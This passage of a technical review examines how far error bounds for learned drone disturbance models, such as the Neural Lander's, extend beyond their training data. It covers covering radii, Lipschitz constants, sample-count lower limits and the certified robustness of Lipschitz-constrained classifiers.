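Shulman's scoring rule is also worth copying. It counts a diverging predicted path as an error of 2 metres instead of dropping it from the average. *ε-WM* (2026) splits its real flights by whole flight, but in a simulated test outside the training range, it excludes a case from the comparison if a model's prediction is not a finite number. This removed only one case, but finding the largest error requires keeping such cases in.

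### The evidence for the Neural Lander

Shi and colleagues trained the Neural Lander's landing network on one continuous 350-second flight. For the first 250 seconds, the pilot flew at different heights so that the network could learn the ground effect. The last 100 seconds contain random motion in all directions, to cover more states and capture air drag. At 100 state estimates a second, the flight provides about 35,000 rows of data, all from one drone in one room.

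The paper gives no test error in newtons, but it compares the network's predictions with forces measured in hover at several heights. The network's predictions are much closer to the measured forces than those of the standard ground-effect formula. This is good evidence that the network predicts well in slow flight near the ground.

The evidence for unseen inputs is much weaker. The recordings cover vertical speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second, but not descents at 1 to 2 metres per second. Shi and colleagues plotted the predicted vertical force for both ranges as a heat map. With spectral normalization the map is smooth, and the predicted force increases when the drone descends, as drag should. They conclude that the network "can also generalize to new input domains not contained in the training set". But they report no measured force for the faster descents, so the map doesn't show how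 large the error is there.

A smooth prediction with the right trend can still be wrong. Suppose the drag on a drone descending at v metres per second is 0.3v² newtons (another invented figure), and the network matches it perfectly up to 1 metre per second. Above that speed, the network's prediction continues in a straight line with a slope of 0.6 newtons per metre per second, the slope at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second it predicts 0.9 newtons, while the true drag is 1.2. The heat map would look just as convincing, but the error of 0.3 newtons would be three quarters of the 0.4-newton bound. Computing the force in the usual way from recordings of a few fast descents would have shown the actual error.

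Shi and colleagues also cite theory in support, namely the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues. It concerns classifiers, which compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For n independent training examples, any margin γ above zero, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem gives, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

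P(wrong class) ≤ q + ‖X‖ R / (γ n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n)

Here q is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. R is the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, times a correction factor. Spectral normalization limits that product, which tends to tighten the bound if the margins stay the same. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some benefit from spectral normalization.

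But the left-hand side is the probability of a mistake on a new example drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Someone would first have to prove a version for forces instead of classes. That version would limit only an average or a probability, and only for flights like the training flight. The training flight contains no descents at 1.5 metres per second, so an average over flights like it gives them no weight. The theorem also requires independent examples, and the rows of a single flight are not independent.

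The paper also argues that guaranteed stability implies generalization to unseen domains, but the stability proof assumes the error bound, so it can't be used to show that the bound holds there. If the error in a fast descent is 2 newtons instead of the assumed 0.4, the theorem doesn't apply to that descent.

Elsewhere in the paper, Shi and colleagues are more careful. They leave for future work unseen states and disturbances, such as the wind from an array of fans, and a closer connection between generalization theory and their robustness guarantee. The paper as a whole therefore leaves the question of unseen domains open.

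*Learning on the Fly* still makes the stronger claim. It justifies its spectral-norm penalty by saying that such penalties improve generalization beyond the training distribution, and it cites the Neural Lander for their effect on the Lipschitz constant. The design choices it compares are the simulator and how gradients are computed, so the comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect.

### How the controller changes its own inputs

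A test set that perfectly represents the recorded flights may still not represent flights with the finished controller, because the network affects where the drone goes. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in use and those in the data. In the Neural Lander's landing test, the drone reached the ground only with the network's help. The network's correction therefore took it below 5 centimetres, the lowest height given for the training manoeuvres, where the network had little or no data.

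The motor commands, which the network takes as inputs, can shift as well. In a steady hover the forces have to balance, so a pilot and an automatic controller need almost the same motor speeds. In a fast manoeuvre, they may pass through the same height and speed with quite different commands.

*Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the missing force depends only on the state, it is the same function of the state under any controller. A model learned under one controller should then carry over to another, as long as the recorded motion is varied enough and the network is not too complicated. The paper reports that further tests on quadrotors support this. The argument is right about the force, but the network learned that force only from the states that the first controller visited. *SkyJEPA* (2026)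 likewise describes learned flight models as often tied to one control policy or to the states that policy visits.

Planning software can increase the shift, because it may select inputs where the network is wrong. Guo and colleagues choose flight paths along which the predicted disturbance is small. This favours states where the disturbance is small, but also states where the network wrongly predicts that it is. In their real flights with the same basic controller, the method reduced the average tracking error from 11.3 to 9.8 centimetres. However, the maximum jerk, which is the peak rate of change of acceleration, rose from 22.7 to 46.7 metres per second cubed.

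Ullah and Baca tested a planner that did much worse and was more than half a metre off the path 75 per cent of the time. They attribute this partly to the planner exploiting inaccuracies in its learned model, but the cause is uncertain because they had not tuned the planner and ran it in a learned simulator instead of on a drone.

The usual remedy is to fly with the trained network, add the new recordings to the training data and retrain, a procedure called DAgger. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) lists this as a next step because its network was trained only on runs flown by a conventional controller alone. Retraining changes the controller again, so the final test needs flights that use the final network, and any later update needs new test flights.

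*Learning on the Fly* retrains during flight, so its data and its controller keep changing each other. The paper acknowledges this limitation in its conclusion and compares it to performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Liu, Shi and colleagues derive an error bound that allows for a shift between training and use, but it requires further assumptions.

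### Measurements outside the training range

Recent work has begun to test learned flight models beyond their training data, and the results vary considerably. Guo and colleagues trained a network on real flights along four paths, each at four speeds, and drew their test data from the same 16 trajectories. They then flew three more aggressive trajectories and compared a physical model with and without the network's correction.

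| Flights | Mean speed | Position error, physics alone | Position error, with network | Velocity error, physics alone | Velocity error, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 1.6 m/s | 0.097 m | 0.067 m | 0.192 m/s | 0.129 m/s |
| More aggressive | 2.7 m/s | 0.114 m | 0.093 m | 0.244 m/s | 0.199 m/s |

The network still helped in the faster flights, but its advantage in position shrank from 31 to 18 per cent. The test error did not indicate this drop, since at 0.067 metres it was almost the same as the training error of 0.064. The error in the faster flights was 0.093 metres. All three errors are root-mean-square figures, so the largest errors were higher.

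In simulation, the tilt-rotor controller's network reduced the drone's position error by 43.9 per cent in a steady wind of 1.5 metres per second and by 47.9 per cent at 3.9 metres per second, which is 30 per cent above the strongest wind in training. But the remaining error grew from 6.0 to 16.2 centimetres, and a safety argument has to be based on that error rather than on the percentage reduction.

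*Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) studies the air that one drone pushes down onto another flying beneath it. In simulation, a network added to a simple physical model predicted acceleration well, even slightly outside the training data. When the drones were half a metre apart, however, the simple model alone predicted angular acceleration slightly better. The paper suggests that the network may have overfitted to the turbulent air at close range.

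A learned model can fail on new inputs that are no more extreme than its training data. *Dreaming Falcon* (2025) tested a learned quadcopter model on new motions such as the change from hover to forward flight. The paper explains the model's failures by suggesting that the model had probably learned the dynamics around particular flight conditions but not the transitions between them. Training data from hovering and from steady forward flight, for example, would not include the change from one to the other.

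Ullah and Baca found the least favourable results. They trained several models on flights designed to produce many kinds of motion, then tested them on separate manoeuvres such as circles and helices. When predicting half a second ahead, the learned models had position errors of 0.23 to 0.26 metres, compared with 0.29 for assuming no change. Their velocity predictions were worse than assuming no change, which gave an error of 0.35 metres per second. The best learned model had an error of 0.48, and a model combining physics with a network had 1.08. For the rate of rotation, the learned models were 2.6 to 11 times worse than assuming no change. These networks predict the drone's whole motion over half a second, during which errors build up, so the figures don't apply directly to a network that predicts only the current disturbance.

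## Extending a bound from tested points to the whole region

An engineer can extend an error bound from the tested inputs to the ones in between, without using probabilities, by bounding how quickly the error can change from one input to the next. The calculation is short, but it requires a great many tested points. It also requires a limit on how quickly the true force changes with the input, and no data set can confirm that limit.

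### The nearest-point bound

Suppose an engineer has measured the disturbance at an input x_i and wants to limit the error at another input x. Between the two, the true disturbance changes by at most L_d |x − x_i|, where L_d is its Lipschitz constant, and the network's prediction changes by at most L_a |x − x_i|. In the worst case the force rises while the prediction falls, so the two changes add up. The label y_i may also be wrong by up to η newtons because of measurement noise. By the triangle inequality,

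|d(x) − h(x)| ≤ |y_i − h(x_i)| + η + (L_d + L_a) |x − x_i|

This holds for every tested point, so the engineer can use whichever one gives the smallest total, which is often the nearest. For the whole region, let E be the largest gap between label and prediction at any tested point. Let D be the covering radius, the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest tested point. Then

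ε_m ≤ E + η + (L_d + L_a) D

Suppose that only height varies and the tested heights are 2 centimetres apart, so D is 1 centimetre. With invented values of 0.2 newtons for E, 0.1 newtons for η, 6 newtons per metre for L_d and 4 for L_a, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + (6 + 4) × 0.01 = 0.4 newtons. Continuity alone would allow a 400-newton bump in the error between two neighbouring heights. That bump would need a slope of 40,000 newtons per metre, but L_d and L_a limit the slope to 10, so the tallest possible bump is 0.1 newtons.

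Unlike a violation rate, this bound doesn't require independent samples. Training data and neighbouring rows from the same flight all count as tested points, although nearly identical rows hardly reduce D.

The inputs have different units, so the engineer has to decide how many metres of height count as much as one radian of tilt. Both D and the Lipschitz constants depend on that choice. Giving each input its own constant and adding up the contributions is often better, because gaps between the tested values of an input that barely affects the force then add little to the bound.

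Zhao and colleagues use the same bound for a learned disturbance. They use spectral normalization to give the network the same Lipschitz constant as the true disturbance, L_d, so the bound multiplies the distance to the nearest sample by 2L_d. In their simulated quadrotor, L_d is 4 and the disturbance never exceeds 3.54. Even if the network fits every sample perfectly, the bound exceeds 3.54 once the nearest sample is more than 3.54 / 8, or about 0.44, away. Beyond that distance, the network has a weaker guarantee than a model that always predicts zero, whose error is never more than 3.54.

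Spectral normalization sets only L_a, which a designer can choose before the first flight. L_d is a property of the air and the drone, so training can't change it. Zhao and colleagues assume that L_d is known, and think an engineer can estimate it conservatively from prior knowledge.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) uses the Lipschitz constant of the error itself, d − h in the notation used here. This constant can be far smaller than L_d + L_a, because a good network's output changes in much the same way as the true function. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the constant is 0.1919, the covering radius is 0.3633 and the largest training error is 0.1161, which gives a bound of 0.186. But the error's constant also depends on the unknown true function, so spectral normalization doesn't provide it either.

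### The cost of covering 12 dimensions

The disturbance model for a landing drone has 12 inputs: height, three components of velocity, four numbers for attitude and four motor commands. Testing every combination of k values per input requires k¹² points.

The Neural Lander's 350 seconds of flight, at 100 samples a second, gave 35,000 samples. Even if the pilot could have placed them on a perfect grid over the 12 inputs, there would have been just under 2.4 values per input, the twelfth root of 35,000. Ten values per input would take 10¹² samples, or about 317 years of nonstop flying at the same sampling rate.

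| Inputs that vary independently | Grid values per input from 35,000 samples | Samples for ten values per input | Flying time at 100 samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 8.1 | 100,000 | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 3.7 | 100 million | 12 days |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1 trillion | 317 years |

A grid with ten values per input is still coarse. If every input runs from 0 to 1, the grid's covering radius is √12 / 20, or about 0.17, because the centre of a grid cell is far from all of its corners in 12 dimensions. Halving that radius would take 4,096 times as many points.

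Arranging the tested points more efficiently than a grid helps only a little. A 12-dimensional ball of radius D has a volume of about 1.34 D¹², so 35,000 balls can cover the unit cube only if D is at least 0.41. Suppose, for illustration, that L_d and L_a are each 1 newton over the full range of an input. The distance term is then at least 0.82 newtons, about twice the 0.4-newton allowance in the landing example. Points from a real flight cover the region even less well, because they lie along a curve instead of being scattered across it.

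Counting hidden conditions as inputs makes the samples even sparser. Three components of wind and the battery voltage would raise the number of inputs to 16, and 35,000 samples would then give fewer than two values per input. Alternatively, the engineer can leave these conditions out of the distance and include their effect in η, which must then cover the whole change in force that wind and voltage can cause.

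### Why a drone may need fewer points

The inputs that occur in flight may lie close to a surface of three or four dimensions within the 12-dimensional input space, because they depend on one another. In steady flight the motor commands have to balance the weight and drag, the tilt follows from the acceleration, and a given controller produces similar commands whenever it is in a similar state. On a three-dimensional surface, 35,000 well-spread samples would give about 33 values per direction.

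This is probably true of most ordinary flight, and it may well explain why learned models work as well as they do. To use it in a proof, the engineer has to show that the drone stays near the surface whenever the guarantee applies, including in a gust or an aborted landing. A stability proof can limit how far the drone strays, provided that it resolves the circular dependence between tracking error and prediction error. The recordings also have to come from the same surface, and a pilot's flights may not.

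If each of the other nine inputs can deviate from the surface by up to 0.05 of its range, the total distance from the surface can reach √9 × 0.05 = 0.15. With the constants above, this also adds 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 newtons to the bound.

Physical knowledge can remove some of the inputs that the tested points must cover. Over a flat floor in still air, moving the drone sideways doesn't change the force, and turning it about the vertical axis only turns the force with it. If an engineer builds these facts into the network, the tested points no longer have to cover sideways position or heading. But each fact needs its own justification. When the Neural Lander flew past a table, the force did depend on sideways position.

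Knowing the form of the force helps much more. Berner and colleagues give the example of polynomials in one variable, where m exact samples determine any polynomial of degree less than m. If drag were exactly a quadratic function of speed, three exact measurements would determine it at every speed. The bound would then depend on the assumption that drag is quadratic.

Smoothness is a weaker premise with a similar effect. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) recall a classical result for functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order α are bounded. The smallest achievable worst-case error shrinks like m^(−α/d) as the number of samples m grows. For 35,000 samples and 12 inputs, this factor is 0.42 if only the first derivatives are bounded, and 0.03 if derivatives up to fourth order are. The error also depends on a constant multiplier,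 so these factors show only the trend. To use the smaller factor, the engineer would have to justify a bound on the fourth derivatives of an aerodynamic force, which are even harder to measure than its slope.

Knuth and colleagues bounded the error of a learned model of a quadrotor near hover, using a simulation, where samples are easy to collect. The quadrotor had six state variables and six controls, and they trained a network on 9 million samples spread evenly over these 12 dimensions. That is still equivalent to a grid with fewer than four values per dimension. They also gave the model part of the physics, so the network had to learn only how the controls move the drone. The resulting bound on the error in the predicted next state was 0.134, in mixed units of position and angle.

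The feedback law steers the drone back to the planned path at each step according to the learned model, so the tracking error equals the model's prediction error at that step. The largest error in 100 test runs was 0.011, about a twelfth of the bound. In a simpler test with four inputs and 9,000 samples, the bound was 0.215 and the largest error was 0.199. The bound was much looser for the 12-dimensional drone, but still tight enough to plan paths around obstacles. None of 500 runs ended in a collision.

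The planner also kept the quadrotor close to the training data, where the bound applies. Knuth and colleagues compared it with a planner without this limit. The quadrotor's largest tracking error per run averaged 0.003 with the limit and 10.59 without it.

### Lower limits on the number of samples

If the engineer knows only a Lipschitz constant L_d for the true disturbance force, a better training method can't remove the need for closely spaced test points. Suppose every measured disturbance is exactly zero, and an input x₀ is a distance D from the nearest tested point. The true force could be zero everywhere, or zero except for a cone around x₀ with slope L_d that reaches either L_d D or −L_d D at x₀. All three forces fit the data, so whatever the network predicts at x₀, its error is at least L_d D for one of them.

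With 35,000 samples in 12 dimensions and L_d = 1 newton over the range of an input, no method can therefore guarantee an error below 0.41 newtons. This is half the distance term of the nearest-point bound, because that term also includes the network's slope.

Berner and colleagues use a similar bump to prove their lower bound for functions that are themselves neural networks. They show that a network with at least three layers can be zero everywhere except in a small cube. If there are too few samples for the dimension, some cube of that size contains none of them. A network that is nonzero only in that cube then produces the same data as a function that is zero everywhere, so no learning method can distinguish them from the samples. Random sampling doesn't help, because at least half the cubes in a suitable grid contain no sample.

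Depth matters because each extra layer can multiply the height of the bump without widening it. For d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and weights no larger than c, a guaranteed error of 1/1024 requires at least

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples, so both the number of inputs and the number of layers appear in the exponent. With 12 inputs, five layers and weights of at most 1, this is more than 10⁵⁹.

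That number depends on how steep the functions in the class can be, so it does not by itself rule out a uniform bound for a drone. Networks with 36 units per layer and weights of up to 1 can be extremely steep. Berner and colleagues also treat a stricter class, in which the squared weights of each layer sum to at most c², which caps the Lipschitz constant at c^L for L layers. For 12 inputs and a cap of 1, their formula requires more than one sample only for errors below about 0.0001. They acknowledge that with strong limits on the weights, the exponential growth appears only at very fine accuracy. For an error of 0.4 newtons, the cone-shaped bump gives the more informative limit.

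They found similar spikes in experiments. They generated random networks as the true functions and trained other networks to imitate them, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. In one example with a single input and 100 samples, the largest error was about seven times the root-mean-square error because the true function had spikes between samples.

Grohs and Voigtlaender proved a related result about functions that networks can approximate well. If nothing else is known about the true function, the number of samples any method needs to guarantee a largest error of ε grows at least in proportion to ε^(−d). This holds however quickly the approximation improves as the network grows. In 12 dimensions, 100 times as much data would reduce the guaranteed error by about a third at best. If the number of layers has no limit, the guaranteed error doesn't shrink as any fixed power of the number of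 samples. The result describes growth rates, so it gives no sample count for a particular drone, but it confirms that the universal approximation theorem can't justify assuming a small error everywhere.

All these results concern the worst function in a class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical functions are as hard to learn, and their theorem covers only ReLU networks. They also prove an upper limit on the number of samples needed, using a simple method that relies on a Lipschitz constant and gives each point the value of a nearby sample. The upper and lower limits both grow as ε^(−d), but they are far apart when the function has many inputs. A better method might therefore need far fewer samples for functions of this kind, but the number would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

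### Why data can't confirm the truth's steepness

The covering radius is at least something that an engineer can calculate. The truth's Lipschitz constant is harder, because measurements only limit it from below. Any two samples give

L_d ≥ (|y_i − y_j| − 2η) / |x_i − x_j|

The term 2η allows for both labels being wrong in opposite directions. *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (Fagiano and Novara, 2013) makes the same allowance when fitting a controller to recorded data. Without this allowance, noise alone can look like a steep slope. For example, opposite errors of 0.1 newtons in two labels taken 1 centimetre apart can produce an apparent slope of 20 newtons per metre.

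Suppose the labels at two heights 2 centimetres apart differ by 0.3 newtons, and η is 0.1. The formula gives (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.02, so L_d is at least 5 newtons per metre. It could be 50 if the force changes steeply somewhere between the two heights. With L_a = 4 and a covering radius of 1 centimetre, the distance term is 0.09 newtons for L_d = 5 and 0.54 newtons for L_d = 50. The data are consistent with both values, but with L_d = 50 the distance term alone exceeds a 0.4-newton bound.

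Set-membership identification, a branch of control engineering, makes this limitation explicit. It considers all functions that agree with the data, given a noise limit and assumptions such as a Lipschitz constant. Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019), in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, call the assumptions "falsified" if no such function exists and "validated" if at least one does, so "validated" means only that the data don't contradict them. In the example, the data falsify L_d = 4 and validate 5, 50 and 5,000.

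*Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) calculates the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with the data, which is the most optimistic value possible. Fagiano and Novara prove that their learned controller is stable as the amount of data goes to infinity, assuming the samples eventually come arbitrarily close to every point of the region. For a finite recording, the engineer has to add a safety margin, and its size can't be determined from the recording.

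A very large margin doesn't solve the problem either. As the title of *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) indicates, a set-membership model turns into nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest samples alone, when its Lipschitz constant is too loose. The error bound also widens in proportion to the constant, until it is no better than a bound on the force itself.

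A trained network that predicts well may still give the wrong constant, because a small error doesn't mean that the slopes agree. Novara and colleagues give the example of an error equal to ε sin(ωx). It never exceeds ε, but its slope reaches εω, which grows without limit as ω increases. With an error of at most 0.01 newtons and ω = 10,000 per metre, the slopes of the true disturbance and the network could differ by 100 newtons per metre. Under spectral normalization, the network's steepness also depends on the cap the designer chose.

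### Estimates from extreme slopes

Knuth and colleagues try to estimate how much the largest slope of the error exceeds the observed slopes. They draw many random pairs of inputs, calculate the slope of the error between each pair, and keep the largest. They repeat this to collect many such maxima. Extreme value theory describes the few shapes that the distribution of these maxima can approach as the number of pairs grows. One of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper endpoint, which is the Lipschitz constant.

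They fit this distribution to the collected maxima and check the fit with a statistical test. To account for uncertainty in the fit, they then add a margin to the distribution's estimated upper end so that the sum is at least the true constant with a probability of 97.5 per cent. For the simulated quadrotor, the estimated upper end was 0.205 and the margin was 0.011.

The method improves on taking the largest observed slope because it extrapolates beyond the data and includes a stated margin. But the probability is correct only in the limit of infinitely many pairs, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. Passing the test of fit shows only that the sampled maxima are consistent with the assumed shape, not that the extrapolation is right.

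The sampling conditions are also hard to meet in flight. The method needs independent samples from the region, which a simulator can provide but a continuous recording can't. It also requires that the same inputs always give the same force. If two samples have the same inputs but different forces, because of noise or a hidden gust, the calculated slope between them is infinite.

Random sampling can also miss the steepest slope when the input has many dimensions. Two random points in a 12-dimensional unit cube are typically about 1.4 apart. Suppose the force jumps by 1 newton as one input changes by 0.01, for example at the edge of a table. The true slope is 100, but a typical pair on opposite sides of the jump gives a slope of about 0.7. Only pairs that are very close together and span the jump would give the true value, and a million random samples may contain none. A reverse Weibull distribution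 could then fit the sampled maxima well and still have an upper endpoint far below 100.

An argument from physics is probably a better source for L_d than the recordings alone. In the earlier example of drag equal to 0.3v² newtons, the slope is at most 0.6 newtons per metre per second at speeds up to 1 metre per second. Each rotor averages the airflow over its whole disc, so moving it by a centimetre should change the force only slightly. Getting a number for the rotors requires an aerodynamic analysis, and that number has to cover the place in the region where the force changes fastest, such as the edge of a table.

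### Experiments with a wrong constant

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, tested how much a wrong Lipschitz constant matters. Their model, K-DAREK, passes each input through its own small network with spectral normalization, adds up the results, and then applies splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. The knots come from the training data. The error bound at a new input combines the errors measured at nearby knots with an allowance that grows with the distance from them and with the Lipschitz constant assumed for the true function.

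Ataei and colleagues state that this guarantee holds only if the assumed Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the true one, and that they estimate the constant from the training data. To test the effect of underestimating it, they trained the model on noisy samples of 10 cos(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 10, and calculated the bound using only a fraction of that value.

| Share of the constant used | Test points outside the bound | Average size of the bound | Root-mean-square error |
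|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 | 0.583 |
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 | 0.582 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 | 0.582 |

They attribute the 1.5 per cent of violations with the full constant to noise in the test data, which is plausible. The prediction error is practically the same in all three rows, so an engineer who looked only at test accuracy would not notice that the constant was wrong. The bound also gets narrower as it becomes less reliable, which makes it look more attractive.

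Even the valid bound is of limited use here. Since 10 cos(x) never exceeds 10 in size, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of at most 10. The average bound of 8.98 is only slightly lower, although the model's typical error is about 0.6.

In a further experiment, apparently without added noise, the average bound was 10.1 with spectral normalization and about 2,379 without it, while the prediction error and the number of violations hardly changed. A network trained without spectral normalization can therefore predict just as well but have a bound too large to be useful. Both calculations took the true function's Lipschitz constant as given.

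The number of knots had a similar effect. Going from 9 knots to 15 reduced the average bound from 10.1 to 2.6, as expected with a smaller covering radius, but 0.07 per cent of the test points then fell outside the bound. A true worst-case bound with a valid constant would have no violations on noise-free data. One possible cause is that K-DAREK divides the true function's Lipschitz constant equally between the two stages of the network, and the function need not divide that way.

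Ataei and colleagues also report violations on real data, when predicting the position of faces in photographs. They attribute these partly to an estimated constant that was lower than the true local variation. K-DAREK had almost no violations on six standard regression data sets, but they point out that any sufficiently wide bound would achieve this.

The most relevant test of K-DAREK for unseen inputs removes all training data from the middle of the region. The true function is one of five simple curves plus a bump, 10 exp(−x²/8), centred at zero. All 50 training samples lie at distances between 3 and 7.5 from zero, on either side. K-DAREK's bound held throughout the gap for all five curves, and its average size was between 7 and 37. For two neural networks with probabilistic error estimates, the true function lay outside the predicted ranges at 54 to 98 per cent of the points in the gap.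 A Gaussian process, a probabilistic model based on the similarity between inputs, failed on only one of the five curves, at 7.5 per cent of the points, and its ranges were much narrower than K-DAREK's.

This is good evidence that a distance-based bound widens where data are missing, but weaker evidence that its constant can be estimated from the data, because the bump extends beyond the gap. At the gap's edge, where x = 3, the bump is still 3.2 high and has a slope of 2.4. Samples near the edge therefore already reveal about 80 per cent of the bump's maximum slope, which is 3.0.

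A bump of the same height, 10, but one tenth as wide would be a harder test. Its steepest slope would be about 30, yet it would be practically zero at every training sample. If the rest of the function were zero, all the observed slopes would be zero, and so would the estimated Lipschitz constant. A network that predicted zero everywhere would then have an error bound of practically zero across the gap, but an actual error of 10 in the middle.

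## Why a Lipschitz-constrained network can still be wrong

Spectral normalization limits the network's slope, which is only one of the two slopes in the nearest-point bound, so it is not a general protection against large errors. Researchers have mostly studied Lipschitz constraints as a defence against adversarial inputs, and mostly on image classifiers. That defence only limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes, so an output that was already wrong can stay wrong.

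### How a small change alters a decision

Suppose, for simplicity, that the gap between an image classifier's two highest class scores is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture. The numbers run from 0 to 1 and the weights have a typical size of 0.05. Someone who knows the weights can move every number by 0.01 in whichever direction reduces the gap. Together, these changes reduce the gap by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the gap was 1, the decision changes, although nobody could see the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by only about 0.03, so such inputs rarely occur by chance.

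Close to any given input, a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum, with its local slopes as the weights. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two groups discovered the problem independently. Biggio and colleagues studied it in 2013 as a security problem. Szegedy and colleagues found it in deep image classifiers in 2014, named the inputs that cause it adversarial examples, and pointed out that the layer-by-layer bounds on these networks' Lipschitz constants were very large.

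One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that many small contributions add up. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) credits this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues and proposes another, that the set of inputs a network assigns to one class has far too many dimensions. Other researchers think that networks rely on patterns that predict the class well but that people can't see. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the field recognises that no single explanation covers every case. A Lipschitz constraint works whichever explanation is right, because it limits how far any given change in the input can move the scores.

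### The gap between scores

If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L, changing its input by a distance δ changes the gap between two scores by at most √2 L δ. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. The decision is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only while δ is smaller than the gap divided by √2 L, a distance called the certified radius.

A large gap does not by itself protect against small input changes. Brau and colleagues compare a standard image classifier, ResNet-56, with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The standard network's gap is 10.2, but it shrinks to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the input. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

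A small Lipschitz constant alone does not protect a network from adversarial inputs either. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes exactly the same decisions, so any adversarial input for the original network also works on the rescaled one. Suppose the two highest scores are 8 and 2 and the constant is 20. The certified radius is 6 / (√2 × 20), or 0.21. After division, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, the constant is 1, and the radius is still 0.21.

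The benefit comes from training the network to produce large gaps while its Lipschitz constant is fixed. Béthune and colleagues show that the temperature, a parameter of the training objective, controls the size of these gaps. At a high temperature, small gaps are enough for a low training loss, so the network can fit more of the data but its certified radii are small. Lowering the temperature makes the radii larger but reduces accuracy somewhat. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a term to the objective that directly rewards a large certified radius.

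A Lipschitz constraint doesn't stop a classifier from memorising its training data. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on randomly labelled images, and it reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on them.

Rescaling a classifier's scores is harmless because only their order matters. But a drone's controller uses the predicted force itself, so dividing a prediction of 2 newtons by 20 would leave 1.9 newtons uncancelled. Béthune and colleagues therefore limit their defence of constrained networks to classification and acknowledge an "obvious lack of expressiveness for regression tasks", where the network predicts a quantity.

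### Looseness of the layer-product bound

Engineers usually bound a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' largest singular values, as the Neural Lander does. This product can be well above the true constant. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The true constant is 1, because the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs, which can stretch distances by another √2, so the product is 2. The true constant is smaller because at least one of the ReLUs always outputs zero, which keeps the second layer from stretching distances by the full √2.

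Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) introduced this example in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They measured distance by the largest change in any one input, which also gives a product of 2, and proved that no plain ReLU network can represent |x| with a smaller product. The gap between the product and the function's steepest slope is larger for functions with more bends. A sine wave is never steeper than 1, but the product needed to follow it grows without limit as the number of oscillations increases.

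Spectral normalization caps the product of the layers' spectral norms, which can be larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant, so it can restrict a network more than the designer intended. With a cap of 20 newtons per metre, a two-layer network can reproduce a V-shaped force only if each side has a slope of at most 10 newtons per metre.

Huster and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and added a penalty on the product. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region, but stronger penalties reduced accuracy on unaltered digits and eventually stopped enlarging the region. Extra layers helped little. Results on the training data were similar, so the networks were underfitting rather than overfitting. For 95 per cent of the digits, the nearest picture of a different digit was at least 4.06 away, so some Lipschitz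 function could have certified those digits up to about half that distance, much farther than the networks did.

Later methods remove part of this limitation. Fazlyab and colleagues rewrite ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 and bound the two parts separately. For the network that computes |x|, the linear parts cancel and the remaining parts give ½ × √2 × √2 = 1, which is the true constant. Brau and colleagues describe two network designs that can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed and bounded region. One sorts the values inside each layer instead of replacing the negative ones with zero, and the other adds each layer's input back to its output.

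Researchers have proved this only for networks with a single output, and a disturbance force has three components. An engineer could train one network per component, but if each has a slope of up to 20 newtons per metre, the force vector could change at up to √3 times that rate, about 35 newtons per metre.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare constrained classifiers by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen value. BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) and the network described in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) are among the best recent networks. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

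| Pictures | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
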